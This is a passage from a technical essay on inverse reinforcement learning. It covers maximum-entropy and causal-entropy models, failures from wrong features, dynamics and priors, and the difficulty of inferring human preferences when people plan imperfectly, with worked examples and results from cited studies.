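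These results measure prediction. The learned weights couldn't be checked directly, because nobody knows the drivers' true reward. Ziebart and colleagues converted the learned costs to seconds of driving, which makes them easier to interpret, and found a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for each additional road segment. But models with different weights produced routes that overlapped with the real ones almost equally well, so overlap is a weak test of whether the weights are right.

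The features also leave some weights undetermined. Every mile counts once under road type, once under speed class and once under number of lanes. Adding ten seconds per mile to the cost of every road type and subtracting the same amount from every speed class therefore leaves the cost of every route unchanged. Data from more trips would not determine these weights, although it could still show how drivers value one road type relative to another.

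*Navigate Like a Cabbie* offers better evidence that inferring a reward is worth the effort. One comparison model copied the drivers by predicting the turn they had most often taken at each junction on the way to the same area. It predicted 85.8% of turns correctly when all of Pittsburgh was treated as one destination area, but only 59.3% when the map was divided into four million small areas, because few earlier trips had gone to the same small area. The maximum entropy model used the exact destination and predicted 91.0% of turns correctly, or 93.2% with information about traffic and the time of day. Its predicted routes overlapped with the drivers' actual routes by 82.6% on average, compared with 62.5% for the best version of the copying model.

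That version of the model had a separate feature for every road segment, to capture whatever the map left out. These features help on familiar roads, but their weights contain no information about roads in another city. The model also used one set of weights for all 25 drivers, so differences between drivers' tastes appeared as randomness. Conversely, if drivers consistently misjudge something, such as motorway delays, the model treats the mistake as a preference.

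### When outcomes are random

In the Pittsburgh model, a driver who turns into a street always ends up in that street. For environments where actions have uncertain results, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the weight of each path by the probability of its transitions:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(θ·f_ζ) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

They offered this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it can fail badly elsewhere. Suppose a driver can take an ordinary road worth 1, or a shortcut over a drawbridge that is up half the time. The shortcut is worth 3 if the bridge is down and −10 if it is up. On average it is worth −3.5, so sensible drivers avoid it. The formula gives a weight of e¹ = 2.7 to the ordinary road, 0.5 × e³ = 10.0 to taking the shortcut and finding the bridge down, and almost nothing to finding it up. It therefore predicts that 79% of drivers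 will take the shortcut, and that almost all of them will find the bridge down.

Gleave and Toyer, who give a similar example, attribute the problem to how the formula handles chance. An unlikely outcome carries a fixed penalty, the logarithm of its probability, and a high enough reward can outweigh it. The model therefore describes an agent that can have the bridge down by accepting the penalty, when in fact no policy can make the bridge be down more than half the time.

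Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by requiring each action to depend only on what the agent knows when it acts. The ordinary entropy of a path includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the agent's choices, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy adds up only the randomness of the choices, given the states seen so far. The difference between the two models comes down to how they value an action. Without discounting, the values are

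- path model: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ T(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))
- causal model: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In both models, V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over actions, and π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). They differ in how they combine an action's possible outcomes to get Q. In the path model, the best outcomes dominate the sum, while the causal model takes a plain average. For the drawbridge, this average is −3.5, and the predicted share of drivers who take the shortcut falls from 79% in the path model to 1.1% in the causal model. The two formulas are the same when outcomes are certain, as in the taxi problem, so the taxi results are unaffected.

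The same correction also changes what the learner infers. Suppose drivers take the shortcut on 1.1% of trips, and the learner already knows from other trips that finding the bridge up is worth −10. With the path model, the learner can explain the drivers' caution only by inferring that they dislike crossing the bridge even when it is down. It solves 0.5 × exp(x) + 0.5 × exp(−10) = exp(−3.5) and values a successful crossing at x = −2.8. With the causal model, it solves 0.5x + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.5 and gets the correct value, x = 3.

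Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model on a simulated game in which three agents chase or avoid one another on a four-by-four grid, and each attempted move may fail. It predicted the agents' actions consistently better than a model that treated randomness the old way. In another test, the learner was given five recordings of deliberately imperfect attempts to hover a simulated helicopter. The researchers had set the true cost function themselves, so they could check the result against it, which they couldn't do with the taxis. A controller based on the learned costs performed at least as well as the recorded attempts, while one based on maximum margin planning did poorly.

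Snoswell and colleagues later gave the 2008 formula a cleaner justification. Of all the distributions that match the features, it gives the one closest to what the dynamics alone would produce. But the formula is unchanged, so it still predicts that most drivers will take the drawbridge.

### Mistakes or hidden reasons?

Economists have long used an equivalent model called dynamic discrete choice. In it, a person always takes the best available action, but the value of each action includes a random amount that the person sees and the researcher does not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if these random amounts follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the person behaves exactly like a soft-optimal expert, so no quantity of recorded behaviour can distinguish the two.

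Which explanation is right matters to anyone using the reward. A taxi driver who takes a slower road may have made a mistake, or may know that the passenger wants to stop at a bank. A navigation system should correct the mistake and leave the detour alone, but the maximum entropy model fits both explanations equally well.

Theoretical work still most commonly assumes that the expert is soft-optimal. Belomestny, Villin and their colleagues assume this in their 2025 and 2026 work, as does *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That paper also shows that the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping when states are continuous, extending a result for small tables of states. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) applies the assumption to two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field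 Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to very large populations of agents. The assumption is also common in teaching and applications. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues presents maximum entropy IRL as a response to ambiguous rewards, and *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses maximum entropy IRL to study payment fraud.

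The assumption is popular partly because it leads to formulas that a computer can solve step by step. The computer can solve them whether or not people really choose this way, but the theorems about identifying rewards apply only to experts who do.

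## Rough terrain: wrong features, wrong dynamics and the choice of prior

A maximum entropy learner can treat an odd detour as random variation. Other methods look for a reward that makes the detour the best route, which is a problem when no reward based on the available features does so. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) describe this problem in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, which covers their work on Crusher, a robotic vehicle for crossing ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Their learner gave every square of a map a cost (a negative reward) based on features of the terrain, and Crusher's planner took the route with the lowest total cost. They aimed to find costs that would lead the planner to choose the same routes as human experts.

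In one training example, an expert took a roundabout path through a grassy area. The features described all the grass identically, so a more direct path had a lower total cost, whatever the cost per square of grass.

Suppose the expert's path covers 12 squares of grass and the direct path covers 10. In each round, the learner raises the cost of terrain that the planner visits more often than the expert does, and lowers the cost of terrain that the expert visits more often. The expert's path always covers two more squares of grass, so the learner keeps lowering the cost of grass. The two paths would be equally good only if that cost reached zero, but the planner needs positive costs. As the cost falls, the planner may start crossing grass that other experts drove around. In the Crusher example, the low cost of grass prevented the planner from reproducing another of the three training paths.

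### Limiting the damage

The remedy, which Arora and Doshi call a normalised gradient, divides the visits on each path by that path's total, so both paths have the same total weight. The grass counts become 10/10 and 12/12 and cancel out. The learner now ignores differences in length alone but still responds to differences in the mix of terrain. If an expert drives along 14 squares of dirt track to avoid 10 squares of grass, the learner still raises the cost of grass and lowers the cost of dirt. With this change, the cost of grass ended up about 12% higher and the planner reproduced the other path.

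Silver and colleagues also compared the two versions on artificial demonstrations, which a planner had generated from a known cost function. The two did about equally well, as expected when a single cost function explains every path. On paths drawn by human experts, the normalised version did significantly better.

This protects the other routes, but doesn't explain the roundabout path. If the expert was avoiding mud that the sensors can't detect, Crusher will still drive into it. A separate filtering step can help find such cases. The researchers fitted a deliberately flexible cost function to one demonstration and discarded the moments that even this function couldn't explain, about 10% of them. Performance on other demonstrations improved slightly. They suggest that an engineer review the discarded moments, since some may depend on something the vehicle doesn't yet sense.

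### Missing, overlapping and badly scaled features

In a test on a two-square-kilometre site, an engineer spent 40 minutes sorting satellite imagery into terrain classes and 20 minutes setting their costs by hand. Routes planned with these costs had an error of 0.56, where 0 means a perfect match with the expert's routes. Learning the costs of the same classes from demonstrations reduced the error to 0.52. Learning from the full set of image features reduced it to 0.43, and the expert needed only 12 minutes to draw the example paths. Keeping the detail lost in classification therefore helped more in this test than setting the class costs better.

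Adding features can create a different problem. The Pittsburgh taxi features counted every mile three times, which left some weights undetermined but did not harm route predictions. Overlap becomes harmful when features that always occurred together in training occur separately at a new site. Suppose all the grass at a training site grows on slopes, and the demonstrations show that a square of sloping grass costs 3 more than one of road. The extra cost could come from the grass, the slope or both. Many learners, including the linear version of Crusher's, penalise the sum of the squared weights. This favours an even split, because 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 is less than 3² = 9. At a new site with flat grass, the vehicle would then add 1.5 to the cost of each grass square, when the right figure might be 0 or 3.

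Even a correct and complete list of features can mislead a learner if their units are badly chosen. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, found this weakness in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which stops when the learner's feature expectations are close to the expert's. Its guarantee rests on the inequality

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖

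Suppose the features are reaching the destination and the number of kilometres driven in a ditch. The expert's feature expectations are (1, 0) and the learner's are (1, 0.05), so the mismatch is 0.05. If the true weights are (0.01, −1), the expert gets a reward of 0.01 and the learner gets 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. The learner has done badly even though its reward is within the guaranteed 0.05 of the expert's. If the engineer had measured this distance in metres, the mismatch would have been 50 and the algorithm would have kept running. The units matter only because algorithms stop at an approximate match, since an exact match in kilometres is also exact in metres.

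Neu and Szepesvári proposed adjusting the reward until the resulting policy chooses the same actions as the expert. They used the natural gradient, which measures each adjustment by how much it changes the policy, so the units of the weights no longer matter. They tested the method on ten-by-ten grids with five features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. In one version they replaced the features with random linear mixtures of them, which could still express the true reward. In another they distorted each feature with random noise of up to half its maximum value. The table gives the average squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities.

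| Features | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient | Abbeel and Ng's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |
| Mixed | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.070 |
| Distorted | 0.016 | 0.138 | 0.247 |

This measure favours the two gradient methods, which are designed to minimise it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is instead designed to obtain as much reward as the expert, and may do so with different actions. The comparison between the two gradient methods is fairer. The ordinary gradient did slightly better with the original features but much worse with the distorted ones, although its results there varied widely.

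### Learning the features

A learner can also build its own features. Arora and Doshi describe two approaches that replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function. A Gaussian process estimates the reward in situations that nobody demonstrated by assuming that situations with similar features have similar rewards. A neural network can learn a reward by using the gap between observed and expected feature counts as its training signal. Either could represent a rule such as "vegetation is a problem only if it is both tall and dense". Networks are also the usual choice for judging text, where nobody can list the relevant features by hand.

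But both approaches start from given measurements. If two squares of grass have identical measurements, any function gives them the same cost, so neither approach could explain the roundabout path.

More flexible rewards also need more data. For Crusher, Silver and colleagues used simple decision trees to add features one at a time. Error on unseen demonstrations fell at first, then rose as later features began to fit noise in the training data. The theoretical upper bound on the error of feature matching also grows in proportion to the number of features, although Arora and Doshi note that for maximum entropy methods it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

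### When the dynamics are wrong

Errors in the assumed dynamics also cause errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a vehicle can follow a gravel track beside a ditch, with a reward of −1, or take a detour, with a reward of −3. On the track it has a 10% chance of sliding into the ditch, which adds a reward of −50. The track's expected reward is therefore −1 − 0.1 × 50 = −6. A soft-optimal expert with η = 1 takes the detour 95% of the time.

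From this frequency, a learner that knows the rewards of the detour and the ditch can correctly work out that the track is worth −6. But how much of this it attributes to the gravel depends on the chance of sliding that it assumes:

| Assumed chance of sliding | Inferred reward for gravel |
|---|---|
| 0% | −6 |
| 5% | −3.5 |
| 10% (correct) | −1 |
| 20% | +4 |

All four rows predict the expert's choices here equally well. The errors appear on a gravel road with no ditch. There, the learner that assumed no sliding would take a detour costing 3 to avoid gravel that really costs 1, and the learner that assumed too much sliding would take a detour to drive on gravel.

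The size of the error follows from the formula for a soft-optimal expert's reward in the grid-world section. If T is the true dynamics, T̂ the assumed dynamics and v the soft value function, then for the same v

inferred reward − true reward = γ × (E_T[v(s′)] − E_T̂[v(s′)])

With no discounting, a learner that ignores the risk of sliding is off by −5 − 0 = −5, which is the penalty for that risk.

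Recordings of where the vehicle ended up could reveal the mistake, but experts avoid dangerous places, so they provide little data there. In 1,000 trips, this expert uses the track about 47 times and slides about five times. That is enough to show that the chance of sliding isn't zero, but not to distinguish 5% from 15% with much confidence. A 5% chance implies a reward for gravel of −3.5, while a 15% chance implies +1.5.

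One real example is Crusher, a vehicle with a long-range planner that ignored the limits on how it could move and a short-range planner that respected them. When the researchers learned costs with the long-range planner and used them on the vehicle, Crusher drove faster and turned less than with hand-tuned costs, but needed twice as many emergency stops. A planner that can turn freely finds an easy way around an obstacle, so even a small obstacle cost reproduces the expert's swerve. The real vehicle can't turn as freely, so it needs a larger obstacle cost before it will swerve. When the researchers learned costs with the short-range planner instead, the rate of emergency stops was not significantly different from the hand-tuned system's. Hand-tuning had taken hundreds of hours of engineering, while the learner needed about three kilometres of demonstration driving.

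### Priors over rewards

When several rewards fit the data, a learner can give each one a probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior distribution P(R), which describes how plausible each reward is before the learner sees any behaviour. They update it with Bayes' rule:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The probability of each action is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where α represents confidence in the expert's skill. This is the action-by-action model from the taxi study, so it has the same label bias.

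The updated distribution, called the posterior, is too complicated to calculate directly, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with a random walk. At each step, the algorithm tries a small change to the current reward and is more likely to keep the change if the new reward is more probable. It plans again only when the change makes the current policy suboptimal. When the learner acts, it plans once with the average reward, as with Lazzati and Metelli's centroid.

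*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation in each step by sampling action values and calculating the rewards from them, which requires no planning. This method handled larger problems than the original sampler and worked with continuous states.

The right prior depends on the problem. A uniform prior treats all rewards within some range as equally likely. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, suits environments where most states don't matter. If a few states are goals and the rest have low rewards, a prior with peaks at both ends of the range works better. Methods without an explicit prior may still have an implicit one. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's original algorithm amounts to choosing the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, when the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's whole policy.

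The first experiment compared the Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. The true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, but the Bayesian learner used a uniform prior. The rewards it inferred were still substantially closer to the true ones, and its policies lost less value. This is weak evidence about priors, however, because both simulated experts were imperfect. One had stopped learning early, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Ng and Russell's method assumes a perfect expert, so the Bayesian method may have done better because it allows for mistakes.

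The second experiment isolates the effect of the prior. In simulated adventure games, an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Situations that differ in one detail often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it hardly matters whether a door is locked. A prior that encoded these similarities gave significantly more accurate reward estimates than uniform or Gaussian priors.

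### When data can't correct the prior

Consider again the site where all the grass grows on slopes. Suppose the learner starts with a 70% probability that the expert dislikes slopes and a 30% probability that it dislikes grass. For each demonstration, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rewards give to the observed behaviour. The two rewards predict the same behaviour at this site, so the ratio is always 1. After 1,000 demonstrations, the odds are

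(70/30) × 1¹⁰⁰⁰ = 70/30

The learner is still 70% sure that the expert dislikes slopes, and all of that confidence comes from the prior.

One demonstration on flat grass could be more informative than all 1,000. Suppose an expert who dislikes grass would drive around it 90% of the time, and one who dislikes only slopes would do so 5% of the time. If the expert drives around the grass, the odds that it dislikes slopes rather than grass become (70 × 0.05)/(30 × 0.90), so the probability that it dislikes slopes falls from 70% to 11%.

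Data can also overwhelm a prior gradually if the rewards make even slightly different predictions. Suppose the expert turns left at a junction 90% of the time under one reward and 80% of the time under another. The first reward is correct, but the learner gives it a prior probability of only 30%. After 100 visits with 90 left turns, its posterior probability is 94%. After 1,000 visits with 900 left turns, the learner would be practically certain of it even if its prior probability had been one in a million.

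A prior probability of zero is different, because no amount of data can raise it. A fixed list of features assigns zero probability to every reward that depends on anything else. If Crusher's expert was avoiding something the features didn't describe, the list had ruled out the right explanation before the learner received any demonstrations.

### What the expert saw and the learner didn't

Medical records often lack information that doctors had when they made their decisions. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, standard IRL infers that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

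Benac and colleagues instead assume that the experts chose well, and ask how much hidden information would be needed to explain their choices. They give each trajectory n its own adjustment to a shared reward:

r_n(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k κ_k(x) z_n(k, a)

Here x is what the records contain and r̄ is the shared reward. Each κ_k is a bell-shaped function that covers one region of the data, and z_n(k, a) raises or lowers the reward for action a in that region. The method first fits r̄ with all adjustments at zero, which is ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL. It then freezes r̄ and looks for the smallest adjustments that explain the actions that r̄ does not. In the example, r̄ would favour B, and the patients with low blood pressure would need an adjustment in favour of A.

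The average total size of these adjustments measures how much information could be missing. This number means little unless the scale is fixed, so the researchers fix the height of the bell-shaped functions and use the same temperature in all experiments.

They first tested the method in simulations where they knew what was hidden. In a navigation task, a hidden instruction told the agent whether to go left or right at a junction, and the learner saw only the agent's position. The average size was 1.2 with one junction. With two junctions, it was 1.1 when one instruction covered both and 2.7 when each had its own. The measure therefore tracked the amount of hidden information rather than the number of junctions.

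The next tests used a simulator of chemotherapy decisions for brain tumours and real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. The intensive-care records had 14 clinical variables plus the time, and clinicians could give a drug, fluids, both or neither. The researchers hid some variables from the learner and measured how often it matched the experts' actions.

| Data | What the learner saw | Match, standard IRL | Match with adjustments | Average size |
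|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cancer | All but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Simulated cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

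The matches are better partly because the method fits each trajectory's adjustments to the actions in that same trajectory. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative, because they grew as the researchers hid more of the useful variables and hardly changed after adding variables only weakly related to treatment. Benac and colleagues warn that the method may be hard to apply to data with many variables, because placing the bell-shaped functions then takes much more data.

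Even with all the recorded variables, the intensive-care data needed adjustments of 5.63. Clinicians may have acted on bedside observations that weren't recorded, but some of their choices may have been mistakes, as may the taxi drivers' detours. The method attributes all the clinicians' unexplained choices to missing information only because it assumes they chose nearly optimally.

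## People who plan imperfectly: wrong assumptions about how the expert chooses

Suppose a person can have a prize worth 1 now or a prize worth 5 in three steps, and takes the first. Their discount factor is 0.5 per step, so the later prize is worth only 5 × 0.5³ = 0.625 to them today. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 underestimates their impatience. It infers from the choice that the later prize's value x satisfies 0.9³x < 1, which puts x below about 1.37 when it is actually 5.

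One more choice could expose the mistake. If the delay shrinks to one step, the person will turn down 2 now, because the later prize is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to them. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that 0.9x > 2, so x is above 2.22, which contradicts the first result. A learner that treats the discount factor as unknown could use such contradictions to estimate it.

This only works if the person has a constant discount factor. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a well-known exception. Most people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, some take the $100. With a constant daily factor γ, the person compares 100 with 110γ both times, so the preference can't reverse. It can reverse under hyperbolic discounting, where a person might divide the value of a reward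 t days away by 1 + 0.2t. At first the $100 is worth 14.3 and the $110 is worth 15.3, but thirty days later they are worth 100 and 91.7.

Researchers have built learners that account for hyperbolic discounting, short planning horizons, attitudes to risk and false beliefs about the dynamics. Each needs someone to choose the right bias in advance. It would be more convenient if the learner could infer both what people want and how they go wrong from behaviour alone.

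### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a learner cannot infer both a person's preferences and how they plan from their behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. The learner knows the policy π = p(R) and has to work out both p and R from it.

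For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed policy. The person who took the small prize might fit any of these descriptions:

- They care about nothing, and take the small prize out of habit.
- In every situation, they get a reward of 1 for the action they in fact take and 0 for any other, and they always pick the highest immediate reward.
- They get −1 for the action they take and 0 for any other, and they always pick the lowest immediate reward.

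Negating both the true reward and the true planner gives another pair that fits the observed behaviour. This pair describes a person who hates both prizes and is as bad at avoiding them as the real person is good at getting them.

Watching the expert in a second environment could remove most of the ambiguity in the grid world, but it doesn't help here because a planner can include a habit for every environment. A machine acting for the person also has no safe policy. Whatever policy it follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

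Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Suppose the shortest description of the person is the sensible one, "discounts by 0.5 and wants prizes worth 1 and 5". A program can use that description to calculate the person's behaviour, then add a few lines that label the behaviour a habit and set the reward to zero. The absurd explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

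That alone doesn't rule out using a simplicity prior. In the usual version, each additional bit of program halves the probability, so an explanation that is 30 bits longer is about a billion times less probable. If the sensible explanation were the shortest, the prior could still pick it out. Armstrong and Mindermann's case therefore depends on a second claim, that for real people the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. They argue for this informally, and it is plausible but unproved. A sensible planner has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so behaviour alone doesn't settle these details.

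### What could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope for inferring preferences. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The paper calls these normative assumptions: beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Soft-optimality is one example. A much weaker assumption, that people do better than chance at getting what they want, would be enough to rule out the person who hates both prizes.

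In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she calls. She may want money and be calling because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be calling because his confident manner makes her think he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain the call. Other kinds of evidence may help to tell them apart.

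If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. But this requires knowing what the program's variables stand for, which is much harder to work out for a brain. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she called with the better hand, that would suggest she wants money, provided she acts on what she knows.

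### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested how well modest assumptions work in practice. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two other assumptions. In the first method, the learner is given the person's rewards in some tasks, uses those tasks to learn a model of how the person plans, and then uses the model to infer the rewards in the rest. The second method uses no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It starts with a planning model trained on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the model and the rewards together to fit the person's choices.

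In both methods, the planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning algorithm. The learner can therefore backpropagate through it to adjust the reward until the network's output matches the person's policy.

The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One planned optimally, five had biases, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The biased planners included a naive planner, who gives in to small rewards along the way, a myopic planner, who sees only nearby rewards, and an overconfident planner, who underestimates the chance of slipping. Each learner got 8,000 policies, and in the first method 7,000 of these came with known rewards. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner obtained using the inferred rewards.

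| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisy | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumed optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Myopic | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
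| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

The first four learners all use the neural planner, so comparing them isolates the effect of learning the bias. Learning it did better on average than either fixed assumption, mostly because it avoided very poor results. But the neural planner is inaccurate. When the person planned optimally, replacing it with an exact planner raised the result from about 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from the planner's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

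The last column supports that conclusion only for people without noise. The exact planner wrongly assumed optimality but still did well with most of the noise-free biases. It failed badly with several of the noisy people. Its successes may also be partly due to the task. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can do well by locating the best square, since the agent only has to go there and stay. A task that required weighing several rewards against one another would be a harder test.

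The second method needed the assumption of near-optimality. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the learner obtained 2.6% of the maximum reward on average, and a variant that alternated between adjusting the planner and the rewards obtained −3.9%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Also, no real person could provide 8,000 complete policies, and people may well have different biases in different tasks.

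### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

If learners can't discover every bias, it matters how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some biases make a reward easier to infer and others make it harder, as long as the learner knows the bias. Wrongly assuming that the person was just noisy did much more damage than any of the biases. In one grid, a myopic person heads for a reward at the bottom because a larger one at the top is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes the person is just noisy infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

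*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, the error in the inferred reward doesn't shrink as the model of the person improves. Suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer whether they like low or high settings. It sees a setting of 0.9 and infers that they like high ones. But suppose that people who like low settings also have a habit of choosing numbers very close to 0.9. If the range of those numbers is narrow enough, the habit hardly changes their overall behaviour, so a model that omits it is almost perfect. Yet the habit makes the observed setting far more probable for someone who likes low settings, so the learner's inference can be wrong.

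Hong and colleagues proved that when actions are continuous, however accurate the model of the person is, any set of demonstrations allows a case in which the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters exceeds half its largest possible value. The proof depends on the person departing from the model exactly where the data fall, and there is no reason to expect real biases to follow that pattern.

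They also proved a more encouraging result. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ̂ the estimate. Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the two are identical. The bound requires both sets of probabilities to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with constant c. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action more attractive. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition.

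The bound is on the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires a divergence four times smaller. It can also be very loose. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R_max × |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*))

where R_max is the largest possible reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this allows D to be as large as 7.3. For comparison, D is only 0.64 if a person picks one of two options 99% of the time and the model predicts a coin toss.

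The experiments are therefore more informative than the bound. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could take a nearby reward of 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a larger one, whose size the learner had to infer. The researchers made the person underestimate the chance of slipping, or discount future rewards too heavily. In both cases, small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

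They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers combined the recordings into one policy and gave the learner a series of models of the player, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the combined policy. The learner inferred the pad's position more accurately as the model got closer to the combined policy.

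This is good evidence that small modelling errors need not be disastrous, but the tests were easy because each learner had only one number to infer, and the Lunar Lander models improved by moving directly towards the players' real behaviour. A researcher who doesn't know that behaviour could fix one bias while making another worse.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Skalse and Abate are mainly interested in using IRL to find out what a person wants, not just to imitate them. Their paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out how each standard model of the expert can be wrong while IRL still succeeds, given unlimited data. The weaker of its two standards of success requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

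| Model of the expert | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Action by action (as in label bias) | Any, if the expert tries every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Soft-optimal (maximum causal entropy) | No simple description | Wrong temperature only |

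The action-by-action model works under many wrong assumptions about how the expert chooses because it always gives the highest value to the most frequent action in a state. If that action is the best one, the learner gets the optimal policy right, even if it misjudges how bad the other actions are. This fails for a person who usually gives in to temptation, because their most frequent action is not the best one.

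A wrong temperature only rescales the reward, which is harmless by either standard. The scale matters, though, if the machine will itself act soft-optimally, because larger rewards make its choices less random. For such machines, Villin and colleagues find that a wrong temperature adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality, measured at the assumed temperature.

For small mismatches, this suboptimality grows roughly with the square of the mismatch. The merging driver, for example, chooses between manoeuvres worth 6.2 and 5. If the learner assumes η = 1 but the driver's true η is 1.1, the driver brakes 78.9% of the time instead of the predicted 76.9%. Under the learner's model, the value of this behaviour, including the bonus for randomness, is 0.0012 below the optimum. If the true η is 1.2, the loss is 0.0047, about four times as much.

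### Small errors in the discount factor

All three models are sensitive to errors in the discount factor and the dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small the error in either, the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards can be 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate had expected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward.

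The cause is potential shaping, which is neutral only under the discount factor used to construct it. In the two-state world from the grid-world section, suppose a person gets 1 for each step in B and discounts at 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.90. The learner can add shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −1,000:

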